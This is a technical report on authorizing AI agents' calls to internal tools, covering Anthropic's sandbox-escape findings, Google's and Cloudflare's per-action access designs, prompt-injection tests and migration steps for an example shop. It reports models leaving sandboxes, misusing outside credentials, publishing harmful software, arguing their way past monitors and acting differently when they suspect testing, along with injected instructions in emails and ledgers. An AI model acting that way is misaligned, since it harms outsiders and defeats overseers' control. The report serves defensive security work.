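The later assessment also corrected the July report on two points. In July, Anthropic had accepted the models' written statements that they believed the internet was simulated. One of those models, Mythos 5, had published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In re-runs, making the environment look more real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing. Anthropic had also been encouraged that an internal research model stopped once it recognized a real company, but when Anthropic re-ran that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of cases.

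The internal research model had started looking elsewhere after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic told the model it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing the target. The shop's support agent might similarly be less likely to improvise during an outage if it had an approved way to hand the customer to a clerk.

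Anthropic stopped its security tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It has since tightened the test environments, added monitoring, set rules for outside partners and included similar situations in its pre-release tests.

### What a lower rate means for a tool's owner

In Anthropic's November 2026 tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running an agent), Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the widely available Fable as the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, so many tool owners could benefit from this improvement.

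Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and in ten of them comes across a credential or an open tool it shouldn't use. If the test rates applied, Mythos 5 would misuse about four a day, and Mythos 5.2 about one every three days. If the worst result is a mistaken $80 refund, the expected loss falls from about $310 a day with Mythos 5 to $25 with Mythos 5.2, and the shop might reasonably put off building a check. But if one of the ten is a token that can delete the customer database, one misuse every three days is still far too many.

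The shop could not really use 3.1% in this way, however, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to give the model an opportunity, and the rate depends heavily on how a test does that. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. But in monitored internal use, Anthropic found that fewer than 0.01% of completions overstepped permission checks. That could still mean up to 100 cases a day for a company whose agents produce a million completions a day.

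Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Whether better models make checks less necessary

If models become as dependable as the clerks' refund screen was, adding a check to every old tool may not be worth the effort. Developers also put safeguards around their models. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

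This argument works best for a tool that only one agent can reach, where mistakes do little harm and can be undone. It doesn't help with a tool like Lilli, because the owner doesn't choose who calls it. CodeWall's agent would still have got in however well McKinsey's own model behaved.

Newer models have not always behaved better. Mythos 5 was newer than Opus 4.7, but it was the most willing of the models in Anthropic's replications to act against outsiders or leave its sandbox. Nothing in the tests before its release had indicated misconduct this severe. An organization that skipped its checks because one model behaved well would have to reconsider that decision with every upgrade.

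Some safeguards share the model's weaknesses. A set of Anthropic's monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. If the refund service itself rejects refund requests from the support agent, that safeguard doesn't depend on how the agent or a monitor interprets the situation.

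Good behaviour also depends on knowing the limits, and often nobody has told the model what they are. The agent at PocketOS had a working token and no reliable way to know that the token's owner had never meant it for this task. Even with checks in place, the model's judgment matters for every refund the shop allows. Similarly, Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, and that its models should have behaved well even without it.

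A check can also improve the model's behaviour. The banner in Anthropic's re-runs cut the share of runs that acted on the real company from 69% to 23%, although nothing enforced it. The refund service's check will block the support agent's request however the model behaves, but if the error gives the reason, a well-behaved model will probably also stop trying.

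## Google's and Cloudflare's designs for authorizing each agent action

If the online shop wants its support agent to issue some refunds but not others, checking the caller isn't enough, because the agent presents the same credentials for every refund. Li and colleagues, who study AI agents on supercomputers, call an agent a *hijacked authorized agent* when an attacker has misled it while it still holds its user's real permissions. An agent can also stray from its task without an attacker, as the one at PocketOS did.

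Google's Beyond Zero (May 2026) and Cloudflare's Agent Access Model (August 2026) both check every action against what the agent is supposed to be doing. Google infers much of this from data about the company's people, documents and past behaviour, while Cloudflare has someone write it down before the task starts.

### Fixed rules and a reasoning system

BeyondCorp's access proxy decided whether a person could use an application. Beyond Zero, by Valente and Zalewski, describes a system that makes this decision for each action on each resource, such as reading one document, whether the request comes through a web page, an API or MCP. Fixed rules, which they call the "floor", apply to every request. On top of these rules, a reasoning system checks for actions that are risky or out of character. It can allow an action, deny it or issue a *challenge*, which asks for more evidence first.

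The reasoning system needs detailed information about the company. AI software reads personnel and project records to work out each person's responsibilities and current work, and how sensitive each document is. It might record that an employee's current assignment requires data about customers A, B and C only. The system also collects logs from servers, employees' devices and agents, including the agents' prompts, plans and tool calls.

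Running a language model on every request would take too long, so the AI does most of its work in advance. It turns job descriptions and documents into labels, and a fast check compares the labels with the rules when a request arrives. A slower analysis looks at many actions together and can detect, for instance, that someone has opened 500% more files than their colleagues. Valente and Zalewski expect this analysis to take minutes.

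A challenge might require the user to explain a request, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. A *containment* withdraws some or all of a person's or agent's access. Sometimes only the security team can lift it, after interviewing the person and their manager.

### SalesGenie and the planning document

The paper's main example is SalesGenie, an internal agent allowed to read sales reports. An employee prompts it, and it tries to open a highly sensitive planning document.

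1. BeyondCorp's checks pass. The employee and the agent both have valid certificates, and both may read sales reports.
2. Beyond Zero looks up the employee, who works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast. The employee's risk score is also raised, because of recent requests that had little to do with that work.
3. It looks up the document, which has the company's highest confidentiality rating because someone could use it for insider trading. Normally only the strategy and finance teams read it.
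4. A rule says that anyone opening such a document must have a work assignment that calls for it. The employee has none, so the system issues two challenges. The employee must confirm that they meant the agent to open the document, and must then get approval from the team that owns it.
5. The employee fails the challenges. Meanwhile, the slower analysis has found signs that the employee was trying to copy data out of the company, and the system contains the employee. In most cases, no human would review this decision.

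The decision here rests mostly on an ordinary rule, which gives the same answer every time and which an auditor can read. The AI mainly supplies the facts that the rule depends on. If it had mislabelled the planning document as a sales report, the rule would not have applied.

The first challenge would also help if hidden text had misled an innocent employee's agent, because the employee could say no. But it requires someone to be there to answer. The shop's support agent starts work when an email arrives, perhaps at three in the morning, and the person behind the request may be the fraudster who wrote the email. The shop would have to send the challenge to a clerk or hold the refund until one came in.

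### What Google has released so far

Valente and Zalewski describe an architecture but give no measured results, so nobody outside Google can tell how often the system catches misuse or blocks legitimate work. On July 27, two Google security executives reported in *Going Beyond Zero* that early internal deployments had improved detection of access abuse, but they gave no figures (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026). They promised further papers with implementation data. When Afifi-Sabet (2026) published the explainer *What is Beyond Zero?* in October, only the first paper was available, and no second one seems to have come out by early December.

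Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, calls the paper "aspirational" in a passage that InfoQ quotes, and notes that Google hasn't built all the components.

Customers can already try a separate Google product in which a language model judges each tool call. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* requires a call to match what the user asked for and to comply with rules that the company writes in plain English. One sample rule, which would suit the shop, is to accept refund requests only for $80 or less. If a call fails either test, a gateway between the agent and its model replaces the proposed call with a denial before the agent can make it.

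The product was still a preview in November. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of a finance agent that reads a planning document with hidden text telling it to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user hadn't asked for it. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer, warns that the judge's verdicts "may vary" and recommends testing it in log-only mode before enforcing them.

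### A ceiling for each task

Cloudflare prefers to give the agent so few permissions that there is little left to judge. Its model is a reference design that also lacks measurements. Cloudflare sells the kind of network and computing services the design calls for, so its argument should be checked carefully, but most of it doesn't depend on whose products a company buys.

Someone first writes a *task template* for each kind of work, listing the actions it requires. When a particular task starts, the system works out a ceiling on what the agent may do:

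$$K_0 = T \cap U \cap G \cap P.$$

Here $T$ is the set of actions in the template, $U$ is what the person who started the task may do, $G$ is what the agent service may do, and $P$ is what the owners of the tools and data allow. If the shop's template for damaged goods permits a refund of up to $80 on one named order, a clerk who may refund up to $200 on any order can start a task with a ceiling of $80 on order 1182. A trainee with a $50 limit would get a ceiling of $50. The ceiling is a version of $A(c)$, the actions the owners meant the agent to use, that covers a single task and that software can check.

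The task also gets its own credential, which names the agent, the person and the task, and expires no later than the task ends. The credential is *key-bound*, meaning each request must also include a proof signed with a private key, so a thief who copied only the credential couldn't use it. The *harness*, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, holds the key and signs the proofs. The model never receives the key. Key binding doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because the harness will still sign the agent's requests.

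Cloudflare suggests existing OAuth standards for this, with token exchange to narrow the credential and a method called DPoP to bind it to the key. DPoP's proof covers the type of request and its address, but not the contents. The proof would still be valid if someone changed a refund from $80 to $800 after the harness signed it. The harness therefore has to finalize the whole request before the check and then send exactly what the check approved. Google Cloud already secures agents' identities with DPoP and mutual TLS, according to its *Govern your agents*.

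The harness and the network controls both enforce the ceiling. The harness can check which operation the model requests and its inputs, so it can distinguish a read from an update. Network controls can often check only the destination, but they also cover any programs the agent starts. If the harness has a bug, the network's limits should still apply. But both layers take their policy from the same source, so an error in the policy affects both.

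The ceiling can also come down during the task, through what Cloudflare calls the *Trust Ratchet*. The policy names certain events in advance, such as reading protected data, and lists the permissions that each one removes. Nothing restores them while the task lasts, not even a person's approval:

$$K_0 \supseteq K_1 \supseteq K_2 \supseteq \cdots$$

The main purpose is to stop leaks. An agent that has just read a customer database is much less dangerous if it can no longer send anything outside the company.

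### The ledger reconciliation

Cloudflare gives the example of an agent that runs a finance team's nightly job. The agent collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two of the company's ledgers and posts a short summary to the team's channel. It can also open a support case with the processor.

1. A scheduler starts the task. The agent gets a ceiling that lasts ten minutes and covers the processor's report, the two ledgers, the support operation and one kind of message to the finance channel.
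2. The agent requests the report. The policy treats the report as protected, so the harness holds it back from the model. The Trust Ratchet removes access to the processor and the support operation, and the harness waits until every enforcement point has confirmed the change. If one doesn't answer, the report stays blocked.
3. The harness releases the report, and the agent reads the ledgers.
4. One ledger contains a planted note telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness refuses. The network would also refuse a direct connection to the processor.
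5. The agent posts its summary. The message has a fixed format with a status and some totals, a size limit and no free text, so the agent can't paste account details into it.

The fourth step works even if the note completely fools the model. Cloudflare acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, a message format that allows too much, or a path that the enforcement points don't cover.

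The example also shows a drawback of this protection. The support operation is meant for genuine problems with a settlement, but the agent loses access to it before it can read the report and find a problem. Opening a support case would then require a new task. That task could receive details from the report only as protected data, so it would start with the same restrictions unless someone authorized removing them. A finance team with many disputed settlements might find this tedious.

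### How the designs compare

Valente and Zalewski use "ceiling" for the reasoning system, while Cloudflare's paper uses it for the fixed limit.

| | Beyond Zero | Agent Access Model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Fixed rules, using labels that AI prepared, plus a reasoning system | Fixed rules, from a template that a person approved |
| What an auditor can check in advance | The fixed rules, but not every label or verdict | The whole ceiling and what the ratchet will remove |
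| Main source of delay | Challenges, which wait for a person | Ratchet changes, which wait for every enforcement point |
| If the decision service is down | Not specified | The agent's actions stop |

Neither company gives timings. Beyond Zero's fast check may well be quick, but an agent can keep acting during the slower analysis. At two calls a second, it could make 600 calls in a five-minute investigation before any containment. Cloudflare's ratchet avoids this gap by applying restrictions before the agent receives the data. If the system has to read a response to find out whether it is protected, it withholds the whole response until that check is done.

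A model that judges every call also costs money to run. In a sample log in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, judging one refund used 1,859 tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge. At that rate, if the shop ran 1,000 tasks a day with five separately judged calls each, it would pay for about 9.3 million tokens a day.

Cloudflare wants its shared policy service to block everything when it fails. This is safer for a refund tool, but an outage would stop every agent at once, and the shop would need clerks who could take over. The sample settings for Google Cloud's judge also block calls if the gateway can't reach the judge. But this setup can also fail in a less obvious way, because the gateway sends a model's response to the judge only if the request used an address pattern on the administrator's list. If a developer switches the agent to a model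 whose pattern isn't on the list, the gateway won't send that model's calls to the judge.

Cloudflare points out that the two designs can work together, with a reasoning system judging only the actions that a ceiling already allows. The shop could use the ceiling for the order number and the amount, and the reasoning system to decide whether the customer's email describes a broken kettle.

### Two tests of checks on each action

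Hagverdiyev (2026) tested simpler systems of this kind in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*. A model may make a different request each time, which makes it hard to compare two sets of permissions fairly. Hagverdiyev therefore had a model read a text with a hidden instruction, recorded its next request, and sent that identical request to four versions of the same service. One version accepted a broad credential valid for any action. The other three limited the credential to the task. One of those three also required a key-bound proof, and another consulted a separate policy program.

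The test used five small models that can run on a single computer and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In 6,374 valid decisions, the models chose an action outside their task 2,054 times. The broad credential let 1,649 of those actions run, while the task-limited credentials let none run. The actions that ran made up between 8.9% and 37.8% of decisions, depending on the model.

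The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hagverdiyev defined a harmful action as one outside the task's permissions and wrote those same permissions into the credentials, so only a bug could have let one through. The permissions also covered only the action and the resource, so they would not have stopped a permitted refund for the wrong amount. A smaller trial on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with its own scoring, is better evidence. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none with narrow ones, and the agents completed a similar number of tasks (five and six, respectively).

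The key-bound proof and the separate policy program blocked no more than the plain task-limited credential did, which makes sense because no one in these scenarios had stolen a credential. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, and no other harmful action they tried succeeded.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway that also identifies the person behind each call. Users sign every message they send to the agent, and each tool call must refer to the latest signed message. The gateway then checks that user's role, the call's inputs and how often the user has called the tool. Without the gateway, 15 models refused between 38% and 100% of attacks in eight scenarios based on real incidents. With it, no attack succeeded, and the gateway added at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it blocked all seven of the attacker's calls but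 also one legitimate first-time payment.

This works best when the attacker and the user are different people with different permissions. Kodathala notes that if hidden text misleads an agent working for a properly identified user, only the limits on that user's inputs and call rate remain as safeguards. A fraudster whose email hijacked Alice's agent could still get refunds in her name, up to her limit.

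### A judge that reads the attacker's text

The most common complaint about Beyond Zero is that a language model shouldn't control access at all. InfoQ quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News: "Non-deterministic access controls are a terrible idea." Deception is a bigger risk than inconsistency, because an attacker may have written some of the text these systems use. Google Cloud's judge reads the chat history, and Beyond Zero's reasoning system draws on agents' prompts and plans.

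In OpenAI's tests, about one hidden instruction in 480 worked on GPT-6 Astra. If a judge independently missed one in 20 of those, only one in 9,600 would get through. But the judge's errors probably won't be independent, because wording that persuades one model may persuade another. For example, Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated.

Some evidence suggests that models can recognize when an agent has exceeded its permissions. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of 286 tasks, model judges and a human agreed on whether the agent had done so in 97 of 100 sampled runs. The model judges had the complete record of each run and evidence of what the agent had changed. A judge that has to decide before an action runs has much less information.

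*ActGov* (2026) partly addresses this by having a model extract facts about a call, such as whether an email address came from the user or from an untrusted message, and having fixed rules make the decision. A deceived model could still get the address's origin wrong, but it couldn't grant an exception to the rules. The fast checks in Beyond Zero have the same advantage. Anything the shop must get right, such as the maximum refund, therefore belongs in the fixed rules.

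### Who writes the templates

The Agent Access Model avoids most of this problem but requires more preparation. Cloudflare argues that the preparation is manageable because a company needs only one template for each kind of task, however often the task runs. If the shop's agent handles eight kinds of request, eight templates cover all 1,000 tasks a day. An employee's general assistant is harder to write templates for, since it may get a new kind of task every hour. A template broad enough to cover all those tasks would restore the permissions the ceiling was meant to remove.

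Cloudflare proposes regularly reviewing logs to improve the templates. The review would identify permissions to remove because successful runs never used them, and permissions to add where refusals coincided with failed work. A person decides whether to make each change, which applies only to future tasks. Repeated refusals alone don't justify a new permission, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine.

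A model can also write the limits for each task. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports that one such system cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while another completed only 60% of 20 tasks. The quality of these limits depends on how well the model understands the task. Li and colleagues let users write the limits by hand, start from a template, or have a model infer them. In their tests, the limits alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding patterns from known attacks raised this to 100%.

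Even a good template covers only what people can foresee about a call. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on a rented computer with read-only access. The purchase is within its limits, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. They propose holding back whatever a call returns until software has checked what the agent could do with it.

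Cloudflare also leaves open how to handle an agent shared by people with different permissions. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob isn't, an agent in their shared channel might answer Bob with something it learned while working for Alice. A company can run separate copies of the agent or restrict it to what both people are allowed to see, but either choice makes it less useful.

### Tools that still accept direct calls

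Both designs work only on requests that pass through an enforcement point, and Kodathala's tests with two agent programs showed how easily an agent can bypass one. The gateway was available, but the programs' built-in tools for commands, files and the web were still on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request.

Cloudflare's network controls would close this route for the shop's support agent if all the agent's traffic had to go through them. But the refund service would still issue refunds requested by any other program that can connect to it, including a new agent that a developer installed without a template, until the shop makes the service refuse calls that haven't come through the enforcement point.

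## Migration paths for tools that agents already call

A company can rarely shut down its internal tools while it adds checks to them. All four organizations in this table ran the old arrangement alongside the new one, and each had something left over.

| Migration | What had to change | Could old and new run together? | How long it took | What was left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's offices | Employees' computers moved to a network with no direct route to servers | Yes, as two separate networks | About 12 years, from 2011 to the last published account in 2023 | Specialized uses that still needed a VPN |
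| Monzo's services | Each service got a list of the services it could call | Yes, because the rules only logged violations at first | Part of a year, ending in late 2019 | No limit on what a service could ask of those on its list |
| Amazon's metadata service | Programs had to get a token before asking for credentials | Yes, with both versions on by default | Six years by 2025, and unfinished | The old version, still on for about half the machines in Datadog's sample |
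| US government | Agencies changed their logins, encryption and networks | Yes, with no time limit | Ordered in January 2022, due by September 2024 | Gaps in 17 of 22 agencies' plans in August 2026 |

Around the government's deadline, the federal chief information officer said that agencies had gone from 81% to 87% complete, according to MeriTalk, without defining what they were completing. Two years later, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that only five of 22 agencies had fully followed federal guidance in their zero trust plans. GAO assessed plans, not systems, so some agencies may have done more than their plans suggest. But it told several departments, including Agriculture, Education and Energy, to finish identifying the people and programs that use their systems, which an agency has to do before it can write rules for them.

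The online shop can start by restricting its agents. It has only a few, installed them recently, and controls the machines they run on, so it could restrict them within days, while protecting dozens of old tools might take years. Other programs on the network could still call those tools, so the shop will probably need several of the five options below.

### Limit what the agent's network can reach

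The quickest option is to leave the tools as they are and run the agent in a sandbox whose only way out is a firewall or proxy that blocks every destination not on an allowlist. The agent must not be able to change this setup. Setting an environment variable that tells programs to use the proxy isn't enough, because an agent that can run commands can clear the variable or open its own connection.

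Docker's sandboxes for agents block private network addresses and localhost by default. With that default, the support agent could not connect to the refund service until somebody allowed the connection. Docker's *Policies* describes three broader settings. One has no restrictions. "Balanced" blocks everything except a standard list that includes AI providers, package managers and code hosts. "Locked Down" blocks even the model's provider until someone allows it.

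A standard list of allowed destinations is convenient but can be too permissive. When Monzo limited its services' access to the internet, it noted that anyone can host files on GitHub, so a service allowed to reach GitHub might also reach an attacker's files there. Monzo therefore wanted separate rules for each service. Its first version controlled only ports, so a service allowed to use port 443 could reach any website. Even so, this version blocked internet access for the vast majority of services, which didn't need it.

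Monzo then built a small proxy for each approved destination and blocked all other traffic to the internet. A service with permission to use the GitHub proxy can reach only GitHub through it. Engineers didn't have to change the services, because Monzo's name servers return the proxy's address when a service looks up GitHub.

Most of the work is finding out which destinations each program needs and keeping the list current. Monzo's logs recorded network addresses, but one address may serve many websites, so engineers sometimes had to read a service's code to find the destination's name. Monzo also ruled out proxies that read this name from web traffic, because it exchanges many files with outside companies over SFTP, a protocol where that method doesn't work.

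An ordinary network rule usually can't allow reads while blocking deletes, because it matches addresses and ports. If the agent reads order 1182 and then deletes it, both requests go from the same machine to the same port on the order service. The requests differ in their contents, which the rule doesn't check and which encryption may hide.

NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes rules for its NemoClaw sandbox that specify the host, port, calling program, HTTP method and path. A rule like this could allow GET requests for orders and refuse DELETE requests. If the traffic is encrypted, though, a proxy has to decrypt it to read the method and path, which gives the proxy access to every password and customer record the agent sends. Rules based on the method also require the tool to use HTTP methods in the standard way. Some old tools delete a record in response to a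 GET request, and an MCP server receives every tool call as a POST.

### Put a gateway in front and close the direct path

An access proxy or MCP gateway can apply finer rules to many tools at once. It identifies the agent, checks whether that agent may use the tool, and forwards the request.

A gateway can also handle logins for the agents. In *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, Posta, Pathan and Kobler describe one that exchanges the tokens needed for enterprise sign-on, so the agents need no code for it. They argue that building the exchange into every agent "quickly becomes expensive and fragile". They work for solo.io and Okta, and Pathan contributed the feature, so they have an interest in its success. Their argument is still reasonable for a company with several agents, whose engineers would otherwise have to write and maintain the same login code in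 each one.

The drawback is a new service that all the others depend on. If it fails, every tool behind it becomes unavailable. It may also hold credentials for all those tools, which makes it a good target for an attacker.

A gateway achieves little while the direct path stays open, because its rules apply only to requests sent through it. Suppose the gateway refuses the support agent's refund requests, but the refund service still accepts connections from the whole network. After the refusal, the model might find the service's own address in the developer notes and send the request there. The agent can still reach the same set of actions, $R(c)$, as before the shop installed the gateway. The gateway's log shows only the refusal, so a manager who relies on it would think the control had worked.

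The shop can close the direct path with a firewall rule that lets only the gateway's address connect to the tool. This works even for software that nobody can modify, but any other program on the gateway's machine can also connect because it shares that address. Requiring the gateway's certificate is more precise, but the tool or a proxy beside it must support certificate checks. Either way, the shop should first log direct connections and move the legitimate callers to the gateway before it blocks the rest.

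### Give each agent a workload identity

With workload identity, each agent has its own certificate and each tool has a list of the agents it accepts. This suits services the company builds and runs itself, especially if they already share a code library or a service mesh.

Agyn, the platform that gives each agent a new certificate when it starts, also keeps other secrets away from the model. Each MCP server runs in its own container beside the agent, and the platform gives a secret only to the container that needs it. If the shop stored its payment key this way, the model could request a refund through the payment server but could not print the key in a reply to a customer. The containers share a loopback address, so a compromised MCP server might still be able to call the others unless they check who is calling. Benkovich and Valkov are describing their own platform and report no results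 from its use.

Authenticating callers with certificates requires running a certificate authority, installing software on every machine and replacing certificates before they expire. The protection is incomplete if a mesh still accepts plain traffic, or if a team gives all its agents the same identity to save time. A certificate also doesn't show which refund a clerk asked for.

### Make the tool check tokens itself

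The refund service could instead require a signed token with every request and make these checks before it pays:

1. The signature is genuine and comes from the shop's own login system.
2. The token has not expired, and the login system issued it for the refund service.
3. The token permits refunds, not just reading.
4. The order number and amount in the request are within the token's limits.

The service applies these checks however the request arrives, so it won't pay without a suitable token even if the agent bypasses the gateway or gets the scheduler to forward its request. A gateway could also compare the order number and amount, but the refund service already has the order database and can confirm that the customer paid that much. Checking in the service is the strongest of the five options for a tool that moves money.

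Adding token checks to the tool itself also takes the most work per tool. Someone who understands the code has to change it, and every legitimate caller needs a way to get tokens, including the clerks' screen and any forgotten month-end script. For a while, the service can accept and log requests that lack tokens, which gives the shop time to find those callers.

The usual failure is a mistake in the checks, as with the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested. The shop should therefore use an established code library and have one team maintain the settings. A developer might also stop after step 2, which would let any agent with a valid token for the service issue refunds.

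### Retire the tool

Some tools aren't worth protecting. To retire one, the shop announces a date, blocks connections to the tool, waits to see whether anyone complains, and then deletes it. The shop should also cancel any credentials the tool used to reach other systems, such as a key for the payment provider. It should remove the tool from its developer notes too, or agents may keep trying to call it.

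Retiring a tool takes little effort unless someone still depends on it. If an accountant uses it once a year, a one-month wait won't reveal that, so the team should keep a copy it can restore. Agents also make it harder to tell whether a tool is still in use. An old administrative endpoint might go two years without a call until an agent tries it during an outage. The logs then show it as active, though nobody needs it.

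### An example with 40 tools

Suppose the shop has grown to 5 agents and 40 tools on one network. Each agent can connect to each tool, so there are 200 reachable agent-tool pairs. A month of logs contains 31 of these pairs. The figures in this example are illustrative.

The shop sorts the tools by the harm they could do, the protocol they use, and whether they have an owner who can change them. It then reviews what each agent is for and approves 30 agent-tool pairs. The five agents share a group of machines, so a firewall rule applies to all of them.

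| Stage | Tools covered | Reason for the choice | Pairs in this group, before and after | Pairs left in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | | | 200 |
| Outbound limits | 16 that no agent needs | One firewall change covers them all | 80 → 0 | 120 |
| Token checks in the tool | 5 that move money or delete customer data | High risk, and their owners can change the code | 25 → 7 | 102 |
| MCP gateway, direct path closed | 12 offered by MCP servers | They share a protocol but have many owners | 60 → 14 | 56 |
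| Workload identity | 7 internal services | The shop builds and runs them itself | 35 → 9 | 30 |
| Retirement | 6 of the first 16 | They have no owner and no known use | 0 → 0 | 30 |

The gateway reduces the total from 102 to 56 only because the shop also blocks direct calls to the 12 tools. If direct calls still worked, the total would stay at 102.

Retiring the six tools doesn't change the total, because the firewall had already blocked agents from reaching them. But it does cut off other programs, which the firewall rule didn't cover. If 60 other programs could connect to those six tools, retiring them removes 360 program-tool pairs that the table doesn't count.

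If each agent had its own network address, the shop could write separate firewall rules and get down to 30 pairs in the first stage. But the tools would remain open to other programs, and each pair would still allow every action the tool can perform. With five actions per tool, 30 pairs would allow 150 actions, and the agents might need only 40 of them. The token checks and the gateway can limit actions as well as connections, so they are worth adding even if they don't reduce the number of pairs.

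### What a month of logs can and can't show

The shop could have skipped the review and allowed the 31 pairs in the logs. *Egress Control for AI Agents* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends a similar approach, building an allowlist from traffic observed in log-only mode "rather than from imagination". Observed traffic is a good way to find out what a system does, since people forget connections and documents go out of date, but it is a less reliable guide to what an agent should be allowed to do.

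Let $L$ be the pairs in the logs and $A$ the pairs the shop approved after its review. The two lists are almost the same length, but they differ in nine places:

| | Pairs | What happens if the shop just copies the logs |
|---|---|---|
| In both lists, $L \cap A$ | 26 | The agent keeps access it should have |
| Only in the logs, $L \setminus A$ | 5 | The agent keeps access nobody wanted it to have |
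| Only in the approved list, $A \setminus L$ | 4 | The agent's next attempt at a legitimate task fails |

Three of the five unwanted pairs might come from the support agent trying other systems when the parcel lookup was down, and two from instructions hidden in customers' emails. The tools accepted all these calls, so the logs record them as ordinary successes. If the shop copied its permissions from the logs, it would permanently allow all five pairs, including any that came from an attack.

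The four missing pairs belong to tasks that didn't come up that month. If a task arises at random, on average $\lambda$ times a month, the chance that $t$ months of logs miss it is

$$e^{-\lambda t}.$$

For a task that comes up about once a quarter, $\lambda$ is 1/3 per month. One month of logs would have a 72% chance of missing it, and three months a 37% chance. The shop would have to wait nine months to reduce that chance to 5%. By then the agents would probably have new tasks, and the logs would contain more unwanted calls.

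Engineers can trigger some rare calls instead of waiting for them to happen. Red Hat tests new network rules on a live system and restarts important programs during the test, since some connections happen only at start-up. The shop could similarly give its agents unusual tasks in a test environment, such as a refund for a parcel that the courier lost, or a customer query while the order service is down.

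The shop can avoid much of this problem by building the approved list from the agent's tasks, as Cloudflare does with its task templates, and then checking the list against the logs. If a pair appears only in the logs, the shop asks why the agent made that call. It tests or removes any pair that appears only on the list.

An agent will eventually need a call that nobody foresaw. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox asks the user for permission when a command tries to reach a new internet domain. This works for a developer at a keyboard, though people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading them. The support agent often has nobody to ask. The safest response to an unlisted call is to refuse it, tell the agent why, and let the agent pass the customer to a clerk. If the clerk approves the call, the approval should cover only that task until someone decides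 whether to add the call to the list.

### An order of work

The shop could do the work in this order:

1. List every agent and tool, with an owner for each.
2. Apply the new rules to all new agents and tools.
3. Limit the existing agents' outbound connections.
4. Add token checks to the tools that could do the most harm.
5. Move the MCP tools behind a gateway and close the direct path.
6. Give the remaining internal services workload identity.
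7. Delete the tools marked for retirement, after blocking them early enough to reveal rare users.

Valenzuela's *The Agent Identity Problem* also makes an inventory of agents the first step, and cites a survey in which only 21% of organizations kept one in real time. Engineering teams usually install agents without telling the security team. Valenzuela proposes keeping any agent that isn't in the inventory out of production. That gives teams a reason to register their agents, but the organization must be able to register them quickly, or people will look for ways around the rule.

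Putting the riskiest tools fourth is a compromise. Peck and colleagues write that Google left critical work until it had a record of success, whereas Monzo started with its ledger. The outbound limits give the shop some practice before it reaches the riskiest tools, and they are easy to reverse. If the owner of the refund service is eager to begin, though, the shop should start there sooner, because a willing owner who knows the callers probably matters more than the ideal order.

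The rule for new tools comes second because otherwise the problem grows while the shop works on it. At Monzo, a new service starts with no access to other services, databases or the internet, and someone has to grant each connection. The shop could require new tools to refuse any caller without a credential, and let a new agent reach nothing until its owner lists the tools it needs. The software that installs programs should enforce both rules, since people in a hurry can easily miss a written one.

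Such a rule is also much less disruptive than changing existing tools. Like the account setting that AWS (2024) added for its metadata service, it doesn't change anything already running, so it can't replace the other steps.

### Exceptions that end

Some tools won't be ready on time. Google allowed temporary exceptions for important services only if they had a concrete plan for a compliant replacement, but some exceptions still lasted for years. An end date that software enforces is harder to ignore than a plan.

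An exception should cover one agent and one tool, and record the reason, the owner and an end date, say 90 days away. The gateway or firewall automatically withdraws access when the end date passes. Someone other than the agent's owner should decide whether to renew the exception. After a second renewal, the organization should either fix the tool or change the rule.

An end date can cause an outage. If the exception for the accounting agent expires on the last night of the quarter, the accounts may be late and managers may demand that the shop remove all end dates. The shop can reduce this risk by having exceptions end on a weekday morning away from busy periods, and by blocking the connection for one hour, a week beforehand, to see what fails.

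### Measures of progress

The most useful measure is how many tools refuse a request without credentials, which in this example is a count out of the shop's 40 tools. Each week, a program on the same network as the agents sends every tool a harmless request without credentials. The program should also try the direct address of every tool behind the gateway.

This test finds faults that a review of the settings can miss. Red Hat describes a mistake in which a template requires the value `true` but is given it as text, so it silently fails to create the network rule. Engineers then believe they have isolated a service that is still open. A test request would reach the service and reveal the fault.

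The shop can also track:

- **Unapproved pairs.** In the example, 170 of the 200 reachable pairs were unapproved at the start. The target is zero.
- **Calls without credentials.** The count for each tool should fall to zero before the shop starts refusing them.
- **Refused calls.** A rise after the change may mean that a legitimate program has broken or that an agent is trying things it shouldn't.
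- **Exceptions.** The age of the oldest one may be more informative than the total.

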